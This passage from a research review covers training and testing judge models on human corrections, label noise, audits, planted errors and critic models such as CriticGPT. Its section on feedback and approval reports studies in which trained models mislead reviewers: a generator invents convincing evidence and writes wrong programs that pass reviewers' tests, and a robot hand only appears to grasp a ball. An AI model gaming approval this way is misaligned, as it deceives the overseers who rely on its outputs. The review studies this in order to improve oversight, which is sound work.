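| About 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| About 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| About 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

Excluding the forum votes, using about a hundred times as many pairs added less than 3 points for the smaller judge and 4 points for the larger one. The datasets also differ in content and quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Trained annotators labelled the smallest dataset under strict quality control, so judges trained on it probably scored higher than its size alone would suggest.

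As Wang and colleagues added forum pairs, the judges steadily improved at spotting inserted factual errors and answers that were off-topic or incomplete, but showed no steady improvement at predicting subjective preferences, on which people disagree. If the same is true of corrections, collecting more of them should help a judge find wrong figures more than learn an editor's taste.

The number of examples of a fault is also a poor guide to how well a judge will learn to detect it. The OpenHands judge detected repeated failed actions with an AUC of 0.94, although only 3.0% of segments had this fault. It was worse at detecting ignored instructions, with an AUC of 0.70, although these affected 40.1% of segments. (Both AUCs measure agreement with o3's labels, which may be wrong.) A repeated command is easy to see in a log, but spotting an ignored instruction requires understanding what the user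 wanted.

### Small clean sets against large noisy ones

Liu and colleagues at Skywork added 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data, but this did not improve their judge. Adding checked pairs kept improving the judge. A judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs (1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture), beat the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion parameters.

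Language models did most of that checking, guided by examples that people had labelled. On their own, the language models were little help. In a smaller experiment, filtering new pairs with them raised the judge's average score by only 0.1 points. Human checking raised it more, by an amount that depended on what the people had to work with:

- Seeing only the conversation and the two answers, they raised it by 0.4 points.
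- With notes on what a good answer should contain, they raised it by 1.1 points.
- With the notes, a strict procedure, and tools such as search engines, they raised it by 3.2 points.

This suggests a quick second look at a correction helps little. Someone checking the revenue report needs the accounts and enough time to use them.

Discarding doubtful labels can also help. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which trained generators rather than judges, used a weak model to label preference pairs. On data about harmful requests, a generator scored 72.3% when trained on the 30% of labels the weak model was most confident about, 67.4% when trained on all the weak model's labels, and 66.2% when trained on human labels. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so these results are limited evidence about current ones. For a judge, keeping only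 the confident labels could also remove the subtle errors it most needs to learn.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried to learn more from each label by choosing solutions that had the wrong final answer but that the judge still scored highly. The judge must have misjudged at least one step in any such solution.

Testing this with people would have been too expensive, so the researchers used their largest judge to label training data for smaller ones. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. For labelling, they chose the most convincing wrong solutions (80% of the set) and the most convincing of those that remained (20%). They estimated from the slopes of the learning curves that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

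The benefit of selecting solutions seemed to shrink slightly in the largest training set, possibly because the chosen solutions were too alike. Retraining the selector during data collection was unstable and didn't help. The selection also left PRM800K with so many wrong solutions that the researchers considered it unsuitable for training a judge on final answers alone.

A developer with correction records can do something similar by prioritizing outputs that the current judge passed but a person then corrected, using the correction in place of the answer key. The developer should also include ordinary outputs so that the judge doesn't learn to treat every convincing draft as wrong.

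### From raw logs to usable labels

Usually, only a small part of a log has usable labels. In the OpenHands data, 4,266 of 150,290 training segments (2.8%) have a survival label. At that rate, collecting 10,000 survival labels would take about 352,000 segments from roughly 89,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues at OpenHands also set aside another 1,083 survival labels for testing, about a fifth of the total.

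Paid annotation loses data as well. NVIDIA's annotators commented on 81,642 answers, but only 3,274 answers had the good and bad edits needed to train the edit reward model. *Dedicated Feedback and Edit Models Empower Inference-Time Scaling for Open-Ended General-Domain Tasks* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another account of that project, describes this dataset as rather small. The researchers made only one training pass over it to avoid overfitting.

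### What label noise costs

A classical result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, from 1988, gives a rough idea of how many extra examples it takes to make up for false labels. Suppose a share η of labels is flipped at random. A perfect judge then disagrees with the labels at a rate of η. A judge that is wrong on a share ε of outputs disagrees with them at this rate:

η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε = η + ε(1 − 2η)

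The gap between the two judges is therefore ε(1 − 2η), compared with ε for clean labels. The number of examples needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so noise multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Share of labels flipped | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

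In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, labeling every edited output wrong and every unedited one sound produced 200 false labels, so η is 0.2. Since 1/(1 − 2η)² is then about 2.8, a developer would need about 2,800 such labels to match 1,000 clean ones.

The result assumes that the judge chooses from a finite set of possible rules, that one of them is right, and that training finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. It also assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, independently of the others. Labels from corrections don't fit this last assumption well. In the same example, a third of the wrong outputs have false labels, compared with a seventh of the sound ones. More data also doesn't fix systematic bias in the labels.

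In the closest experimental check, Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 33.6% of the labels flipped. At that error rate, the formula would require 9.3 times as much data. The gain still followed roughly the same slow curve, but they didn't report how many extra comparisons were needed to make up for the noise. Their flips also fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a false label probably does less harm than it would on a random pair.

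A developer can also use the formula to decide whether to pay for a second check. Reducing false labels from 20% to 5% cuts the number of corrections needed by a factor of 2.25. If labels are the main cost, the check saves money as long as it costs less than 1.25 times the original label. When corrections are free, collecting more of them may be cheaper than checking them, provided the errors are random.

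### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a judge catches about 80% of wrong totals, and a developer wants to measure this recall to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of known failures is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the expected recall and d is the margin of error. Here, p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, d² is 0.0025, and 1.96² is 3.84. So n is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246. The developer needs that many for each kind of failure, and can't use them for training.

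If a rare failure occurs in 0.5% of outputs and people notice half the cases, they find it in 0.25% of outputs. Collecting 246 examples would then require 246/0.0025 = 98,400 reviewed outputs. Accepting a margin of error of 10 percentage points instead of 5 would cut this to about 25,000. Either sample would measure the judge's recall only on failures that people noticed, and the ones they missed may be harder for the judge to detect.

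Having another model label more outputs doesn't necessarily help, because the result depends on that model's accuracy. *The RAT* (2026), a method for evaluating systems that look up documents before answering, combined 200 human-labelled examples with 500 or 5,000 labelled by a model. The model often gave false positives, and the paper concludes that many noisy labels can't replace even a modest number of human ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, for estimating how often a generator is right, a fixed number of human labels is sometimes better used to measure a judge's error rates and correct for them.

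### A costed example

Suppose an accounting firm's AI drafts 10,000 report sections a month, each about 14 sentences long. The firm wants a verifier that flags faulty sections. It expects the following in a year:

1. The AI drafts 120,000 sections. Client permissions and missing fields leave complete records for half of them, or 60,000.
2. Staff edit 30% of these, which gives 18,000 edits. As in the 1,000-output example, two thirds of the edits, or 12,000, fix real faults.
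3. A language model sorts the edits. It keeps 90% of the real fixes and wrongly keeps 20% of the rest, which leaves 10,800 real fixes and 1,200 false ones.
4. The firm sets aside 984 failures for testing, 246 for each of four common kinds. About 11,000 edits remain for training.

In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two people each checked 500 Luxembourgish sentences in six hours, or 43 seconds per sentence. At that speed, reviewing a 14-sentence section takes ten minutes, though checking figures against accounts could well take longer. The other times and prices are assumptions, including the staff cost of $60 an hour.

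| Work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check 2,000 of the sorted edits | 3 minutes each, 100 hours | $6,000 |
| Review 2,000 unedited sections | 10 minutes each, 333 hours | $20,000 |
| Confirm 984 test failures | 5 minutes each, 82 hours | $4,920 |
| Sort 18,000 edits with a language model | $0.05 each | $900 |
| Build the pipeline | One engineer for three months at $15,000 a month | $45,000 |
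| Train the judge | Allowance for computing | $2,000 |
| Total | | $78,820 |

The engineer accounts for more than half of the total. Reviewing unedited sections is the most expensive part of the labelling, but it gives the firm about 1,700 sections confirmed as sound and nearly 300 faults that staff had missed. It also lets the firm estimate c, the share of faults that people catch, which it needs to train on the remaining unedited sections.

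If the firm instead hired accountants to correct 10,000 drafts at 20 minutes each, the corrections alone would cost $200,000. Simple comparisons would cost less, but they wouldn't show where the faults were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests $2–5 per comparison as a rule of thumb, so 10,000 would cost $20,000–50,000.

Even this firm would have trouble collecting enough examples of rare failures. If a failure occurs in 0.5% of sections and staff notice it half the time, the firm's complete records would contain only 150 examples a year. Collecting 246 for the test would take about 20 months and leave none for training.

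### What unlabelled data and a strong base model can save

Before training anything, the firm could test whether an adjusted general-purpose judge is good enough. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that a simple statistical correction using a small number of human labels could improve existing judges' ratings. Putting labelled examples in the judge's instructions worked poorly by comparison. Reviewing 200 sections would take the firm 33 hours and cost $2,000.

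Choosing those sections well may matter more than choosing many. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes small programs that grade search results. Giving it 16 human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with human graders by 0.096 to 0.166, on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest changed agreement by at most 0.031. The firm should therefore include sections of every quality, from unusable to excellent.

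When a judge does need training, starting from a stronger model can replace a lot of labels. In *WorldPM*, the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 78.0 with about 7,000 pairs, close to the 78.6 that the 7-billion-parameter judge scored with 800,000. Training first on forum votes had a similar effect, raising the smaller judge's score to 78.5 with the same 7,000 pairs. The votes helped less when there were more pairs, adding 3.3 points to the larger judge's score with 7,000 pairs but only 0.3 with 800,000.

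Unlabelled records of the firm's own work can help too. At OpenHands, the judge got better at choosing among attempts when it learned the 24 features from every segment, without any more survival labels. Labelling all 150,290 segments with o3, at 17 seconds each, would take about 710 hours of model time, which can run in parallel.

Some judges need no human labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a few thousand trainable parameters to an otherwise fixed model that reads text and images. The judge beat GPT-4o, now an old model, by 6.6 points on one benchmark and matched it on two others. But a judge trained without human labels can't learn an accounting firm's own standards. A good starting model doesn't always remove the need for labels, either. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) still used 150,000 manually labelled examples after its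 initial training.

However the firm trains its judge, it still needs a test set with about 246 confirmed failures of each kind to measure recall to within 5 points.

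## Which failures do corrections miss, and how can the gaps be filled?

A correction exists only if somebody noticed a fault and thought it worth fixing. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the errors that remain aren't a random sample of the original ones. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the clinician has to notice what isn't there. Clinicians' edits would therefore probably give a judge model many examples of misheard words but few of omissions, such as a missing allergy.

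Edits of taste put false faults into the data, but missed errors leave no trace at all. Corrections of quarterly reports would leave out at least five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Best chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| An error that looks right | A wrong growth rate that fits the rest of the text | A careful audit of unedited reports |
| A fault that shows up later | A revenue forecast that fails after six months | A record of later outcomes |
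| A rare, severe failure | One client's figures appear in another client's report | Planted errors |
| Work that no reviewer can assess | A statistical model that nobody at the firm understands | Errors planted in experts' work |
| A new model's new error | An invented accounting rule, from a generator that never used to cite rules | An audit after each change of model |

### Feedback reflects what the reviewer saw

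*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, so people rewarded it. Their feedback was fair given what they believed had happened, but misleading about what the hand had done.

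Lang and Forré turn this into a mathematical model. In simplified notation, a reviewer gives an output the score

score = Σ_k w_k b_k

where b_k is how strongly the reviewer believes that feature k is present, and w_k is how much the reviewer likes or dislikes that feature. The score the output deserves uses the same weights, but replaces each belief b_k with the truth.

In one example, a reviewer assesses four pieces of code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, which the reviewer overlooks. The reviewer therefore believes that all four pieces have zero vulnerabilities, so the weight on vulnerabilities is always multiplied by zero. The feedback fits any value of that weight, including a positive one, so a judge could match the reviewer's scores perfectly and still reward vulnerabilities.

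Suppose a reviewer values valid code at 2 and a vulnerability at −5. Valid code with a hidden vulnerability should score −3, but the reviewer misses the vulnerability and gives it 2. A developer who assumes the reviewer saw everything will conclude that vulnerabilities don't matter to the reviewer.

Lang and Forré show that a single extra example can resolve this, if the reviewer notices the vulnerability in it and the developer knows what the reviewer believed in each case. Without that knowledge, the developer sees two similar pieces of code, one scored 2 and the other −3. If other examples fix the value of valid code at 2, the best compromise is a weight of −2.5 for vulnerabilities, half the right penalty. If the reviewer noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the weight would be −0.5.

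The paper is purely theoretical and concedes that nobody can specify a reviewer's beliefs exactly. It suggests using large AI models to approximate them. A developer with correction records could start with something simpler, such as recording which documents the accountant opened. If the accountant never opened the accounts, leaving "$4.8m" unchanged is very weak evidence that the figure is right.

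### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

If reviewers approve errors that look right, a generator trained to win their approval might learn to make such errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a generator answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and in the other, it wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program.

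For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the generator against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the reviewers, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
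|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the generator's outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct. The trained generator invented more convincing evidence for its answers. Its wrong programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote, and were harder to read. The reviewers tried at least as hard on the trained generator's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the untrained generator's. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a generator on true correctness, it became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often.

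Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the experiment on stories. Training gave the generator little incentive to answer correctly. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The generator was given only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

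Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer generator and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer generator but stories cut short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

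The original percentages are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary training misleads people, though Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism also applies to judges trained on corrections. A judge given the revenue sentence without the accounts can learn only which sentences sound right, just like the reward model that was not given the story.

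### Estimating errors from two reviewers

A developer can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by having two people check the same work independently. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 20 of the second reviewer's 30, or two thirds. If that reviewer catches two thirds of all errors, the 40 they found are two thirds of the total:

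total = 40 × 30/20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so they missed about 10. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares this method with other ways of estimating defects and lists the three counts it needs: the errors found only by the first inspector (here 20), only by the second (10), and by both (20).

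The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard formula gives a margin of about 10 errors either way, so the reviewers could have missed anywhere from 0 to 20. False alarms also distort the estimate. If 5 of the items that only the first reviewer flagged weren't errors, the estimated total falls from 60 to 53.

The larger problem is that the two reviewers probably miss the same things. Suppose a batch of reports contains 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones:

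| | Each reviewer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy errors | 40 | 32 |
| 50 hard errors | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 34 |

The estimated total is 50 × 50/34, or about 74, although there are 100 errors. Together the reviewers have found 66 different errors, so they would think they had missed about 8, but they have missed 34. The overlap is large because both lists consist mostly of easy errors, which makes each reviewer look more thorough than they are. If neither reviewer could find any hard errors, the estimate would be 50, and they would think they had missed only the few easy errors that neither found.

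Two reviewers with different expertise would miss fewer of the same errors, but both should check everything. If one checks only the figures and the other only the prose, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. Using a judge as the second reviewer would be cheaper, but a judge trained on the first reviewer's corrections will have learned to find the same errors, so the estimate will again be too low.

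### Auditing work that people approved

The most direct way to find missed errors is to check a random sample of the outputs that nobody edited. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They ran CriticGPT, a code critic they had trained based on GPT-4, on a large set of ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low.

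The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, so it isn't an estimate of how many "flawless" answers were bad. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that the second reviewers found without help. But the critic helped people find about four times as many serious problems per answer they read. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken critique.

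In a sensible audit, reviewers would therefore check a random sample to estimate how often each fault occurs, and a separate sample chosen by a critic to find more examples for training. Mixing the two samples would make faults look more common than they are.

Auditors miss errors too, which inflates the estimate of c, the share of faulty outputs that people edit. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, people edited 200 of the 300 faulty ones, so c was 0.67. If auditors catch only two thirds of the 100 remaining faults, the developer will estimate c at 200/267, or 0.75. The developer can get some idea of how many faults auditors miss by having two of them check part of the sample independently.

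Random audits are also poor at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance that n random outputs contain none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Suppose the accounting firm in the costed example audits 2,000 unedited sections and never finds one client's figures in another client's report. It can then be fairly confident that this happens in less than 0.15% of unedited sections, but with 84,000 such sections a year, there could still be up to 126 leaks annually. This estimate holds only if the auditors would recognise a leak when they saw one.

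The best time for an extra audit is just after the firm changes its generator, because old corrections describe the old generator's mistakes. A newer model may invent sources instead of getting totals wrong, and its errors may be harder to see. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had models of different sizes write summaries and critiques. The larger models were better at criticising summaries, but the flaws in their own summaries were harder to find.

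### Waiting for the outcome

Corrections can miss faults that become visible only when somebody relies on the work. A tax authority may reject a filing, or a client may notice a year later that a report used the wrong exchange rate. Published tests of judges trained on such delayed outcomes are hard to find, and OpenHands' measure of code survival doesn't track code after the merge.

Delayed labels are incomplete while people are still finding faults. Suppose the firm knows from past years that, of the errors clients eventually report, they report half within six months. If clients have reported 10 errors in six-month-old reports, they will probably report about 10 more. A six-month-old report without complaints should therefore count as unlabelled, and the firm can correct for the missing faults as it does for unedited outputs, with c set to 0.5. This correction still misses errors that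 no client will ever report.

Outcomes also depend on luck. If a memo gives a product launch an 80% chance of success and the launch fails, the estimate may still have been right. A judge trained to penalise every failed forecast would learn to penalise reasonable risks. A better test is whether forecasts of 80% come true about 80% of the time, but this requires many forecasts. By the time enough outcomes are known, the firm will probably have replaced the generator that made them. Delayed outcomes may therefore be more useful for checking whether a judge's past scores predicted results than for supplying most of its training data.

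### Planting errors on purpose

With planted errors, unlike with audits or outcomes, the developer knows where each fault is before anyone looks for it. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw and to record what it was. Other people then looked for flaws, some with the help of eight critiques from a language model. They found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

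The critiques also helped with ordinary summaries. People criticised 78% of the model's summaries with help and 54% without. Much of this increase came from minor complaints, but the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest. When the people who wrote the misleading summaries checked other people's complaints about them, they considered 71% of the complaints made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without. Even with help, people missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

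McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used planted errors to train CriticGPT as well as to test it:

1. A contractor edited a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then explained the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. (OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule.)
3. The contractor ranked three critiques written by models along with their own explanation, and recorded whether each critique caught the planted bug.
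4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

People often disagreed about which of two critiques was better without being told what was wrong with the code, but agreed much more when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code performed far worse in automated tests.

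On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the bugs than people did, even though the human critics spent a median of about fifty minutes on each task and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. But a person had already found these bugs when rating ChatGPT's answers, so the test set, like a set of corrections, contains no natural bug that the original rater missed. The natural bugs were also less severe and easier to spot than the planted ones. The study looked for natural errors that people had overlooked only in its audit of "flawless" answers.

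CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did, both by inventing bugs and by flagging trivial details. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone. But they weren't more thorough than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms.

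The planted bugs also limited what CriticGPT looked for. Before the researchers added a search step that produced longer critiques, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A firm that plants only wrong totals should likewise expect a judge that ignores missing paragraphs.

One remedy is to plant errors of many kinds and measure detection separately for each kind. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants 145 errors in research manuscripts, for example by changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results, strengthening a claim beyond the evidence, or reversing the direction of an effect. Most contradict something else in the manuscript, so a careful reader can find them without outside knowledge. The same method could be used on quarterly reports.

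Results can differ sharply between kinds of error. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts about ten publications and had a language model check it. The model caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four random passages. It caught none of the 40 entries the researchers had misplaced by swapping rows or columns, and even cited page numbers to support them. Each swapped entry was a real fact from one of the publications, but in the wrong place. An average over all these errors would hide the complete failure on swapped entries.

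The firm can also plant errors to test its reviewers. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and find 24 natural errors of the same kind, there were probably about 40 natural errors in total. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones, and OpenAI's planted bugs weren't. The firm must remove every planted error before a client sees the report.

### When nobody can check the work

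For some outputs, no available reviewer can tell whether the work is right. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a model's critiques to help them choose the correct one of two solutions to difficult programming problems. The contractors had a 20-minute limit and could not run the code, and the critiques made no significant difference. Current models are far more capable than the early critic used, but the experiment shows that a critic can help with ordinary code and be of little use on harder problems.

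Planting errors gets around part of this difficulty, because adding a mistake to correct work is easier than finding one that is already there. A small experiment tested this on mathematical proofs, using o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, as the judge. The experimenter started with 2,000 proofs from an online reference work and had GPT-4.1, a weaker model at maths, insert subtle mistakes. Without any grading by mathematicians, o4-mini then learned to state how confident it was that a proof was correct. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its confidence and the truth (1 for a correct proof, 0 for a flawed one), so giving a flawed proof a 20% chance of being correct scored 0.8.

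This reward encourages overconfidence. If a judge estimates a 70% chance that a proof is correct, its expected reward is 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. If the distance were squared, the judge would maximize its expected reward by reporting its actual estimate.

The judge still improved on a very different test, in which it graded AI solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Training reduced the average difference between its total scores and those of human experts from about 11 points out of 42 to 5.9. The trained judge also chose the best of four solutions from other models, which raised the score of o3, a stronger OpenAI model, by 32%. When the untrained o4-mini chose, scores fell.

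This is encouraging evidence that a judge trained on planted mistakes can recognise natural ones, but it comes from very few problems. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the judge improved with training but was still worse than o3. Three open models barely improved at either competition, so the method may need a strong model to start with. The trained judge was also less accurate on stronger models' solutions and tended to overrate its own solutions. A firm using such a judge would need to keep testing it as the firm's generators improve.

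### Training a verifier without human grading

In some fields, a developer may not need human corrections. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier to find faults in mathematical and scientific reasoning without human grading. A model that can't find a mistake unaided can often find it when shown a correct solution, and their method relies on this.

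Their method uses the same model in two roles. The teacher reads a problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution. The student reads only the problem and the attempt. Both give a verdict and written feedback, and training minimises

L = L_imitate + λL_verdict

L_imitate measures how far the student's responses are from those the teacher would give. L_verdict rewards the student for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt, and λ sets the weight of this reward. After training, the student works without reference solutions. The student has to be trained on responses it writes itself. When Wu and Raghunathan trained it to copy the teacher's responses instead, it didn't improve, and they suggest that it couldn't recover once its own writing departed from the examples.

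They tested the verifier by letting a generator revise each solution until the verifier accepted it or 20 rounds had passed. The generator was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the verifier started from the same model. The table gives the share of science problems that the generator solved.

| Verifier | Hardest problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
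| Untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained | 21.0% | 42.4% |

With the trained verifier, the small generator also beat an unaided model about thirty times its size, which solved 8.0% of the hardest problems. The gains in mathematics were smaller. On hard problems, the generator's success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one accepted three to five times as many correct solutions.

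The method doesn't require human grading, but it still depends on human knowledge because every training problem needs a reference solution. Such solutions exist for textbook problems but not for most office work.

A corrected report could serve as the reference, although Wu and Raghunathan didn't try this. The teacher would see both the draft and the accountant's corrected version, write feedback on the draft, and train a student that sees only the draft and the accounts. Each correction would then yield detailed feedback without the accountant having to explain anything. But if the accountant overlooked a wrong headcount, the reference would contain it too, and the teacher could easily take that as confirmation that the draft was right.

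## How should such a judge be tested, and what happens when a model is trained against it?

A judge trained on corrections can pass a test without learning much about quality, because recognising human wording is often enough to pick out the corrected version. Test pairs from the same records as the training data allow the same shortcut, so they won't reveal the problem.

### Has the judge learned quality or human wording?

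It is hard to tell whether a judge recognises small improvements or responds to human phrasing. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a judge of prose on edited paragraphs. They then undid all the editors' changes in their test paragraphs and reapplied them one at a time. Each change raised the judge's median score by 0.2, although the judge had seen only unedited and fully edited paragraphs in training. Either kind of judge would be expected to produce this result, since each change also added human phrasing.

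Pairs of human texts make a better test, because a judge can't pick the better text by detecting AI wording. The benchmark has 300 such pairs, each matching a passage by an award-winning author with an imitation by a creative-writing student. The best judge beat chance on these pairs, which the AI detector failed to do, but five of the seven judges trained from Llama scored below 50%. Creative-writing students had also edited the training paragraphs, so the Llama judges may have learned to favour the students' kind of prose.

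*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) later tested the judge on new material, comparing its scores with the number of faults people marked in each text. The strength of the correlation was 0.48 on news and 0.19 on MS MARCO, a collection built from search queries. The judge's scores accounted for about 23% of the variation in marked faults on news and 4% on MS MARCO.

The most direct control is a pair in which a person's edit makes the text worse. An accountant could reword a sound AI sentence and change a correct $4.6m to $4.8m. A judge that favors human wording will prefer the faulty version. If half the test pairs are ordinary corrections and half are harmful edits, that judge will score about 50%, while a judge that checks the figures can do well on both halves. The harmful edits have to include as much rewording as the corrections, or the judge could still tell them apart by style.

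A second control is to have a language model rewrite both versions in the same style. If the judge's accuracy drops sharply, it was probably relying on the wording. Somebody has to check that the rewritten draft still contains the original fault, because language models tend to fix mistakes as they rewrite.

Length needs its own control because a judge trained on many pairs in which the correction is longer than the draft could learn to prefer longer text. The corrected revenue sentence, for example, has eleven words and the draft has nine. A developer can test the judge on pairs of nearly equal length, and separately on pairs in which the correction shortened the text.

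Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches preference pairs for surface features that predict the label. On RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for judges, nine of the ten most predictive features in one part concerned length and formatting rather than words. In the part on factual accuracy, markdown headers predicted the label. A developer could run the same search on correction pairs, then add or remove pairs until the strongest cues no longer predict the label. As a cruder check, the developer could run an ordinary AI detector on the test pairs. If the detector scores as well as the judge, the judge's accuracy is no evidence that it learned anything beyond detecting AI text.

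### A judge of philosophical arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) used rewriting to test a judge for a similar shortcut. The judge rates critiques of arguments in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, which have no answer key. It learned from expert ratings instead of corrections.

The ratings come from a hand-built dataset described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target, then gave an overall rating. A short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the critiques, so a judge trained on the dataset learns largely from her judgement.

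Cooper and colleagues measure a judge by how badly it misorders critiques of the same position. For each pair in the wrong order, the penalty is proportional to the difference between the two human ratings. For example, if a person rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the judge swaps the lower two, a penalty equal to the difference gives an error of 0.4 divided by the three possible pairs, or 0.13. Random ratings gave an average error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best of the untrained models tested in 2025, gave 0.080.

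Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could score well on this dataset for the wrong reasons. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising the researchers' style rather than by evaluating the philosophy.

The researchers trained the judge from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The judge answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and its score is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. Training pushes those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. This penalises near misses less than large ones and stops the judge from matching a middling rating by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest digits.

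The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and training reduced the error every time. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had no special training but reasoned in writing three times per critique. In one split, training on 343 critiques reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076. Longer training was tried only on that split. Training for four times as long, on only 262 critiques, reduced the error to 0.053, so the main results probably understate what the method can do.

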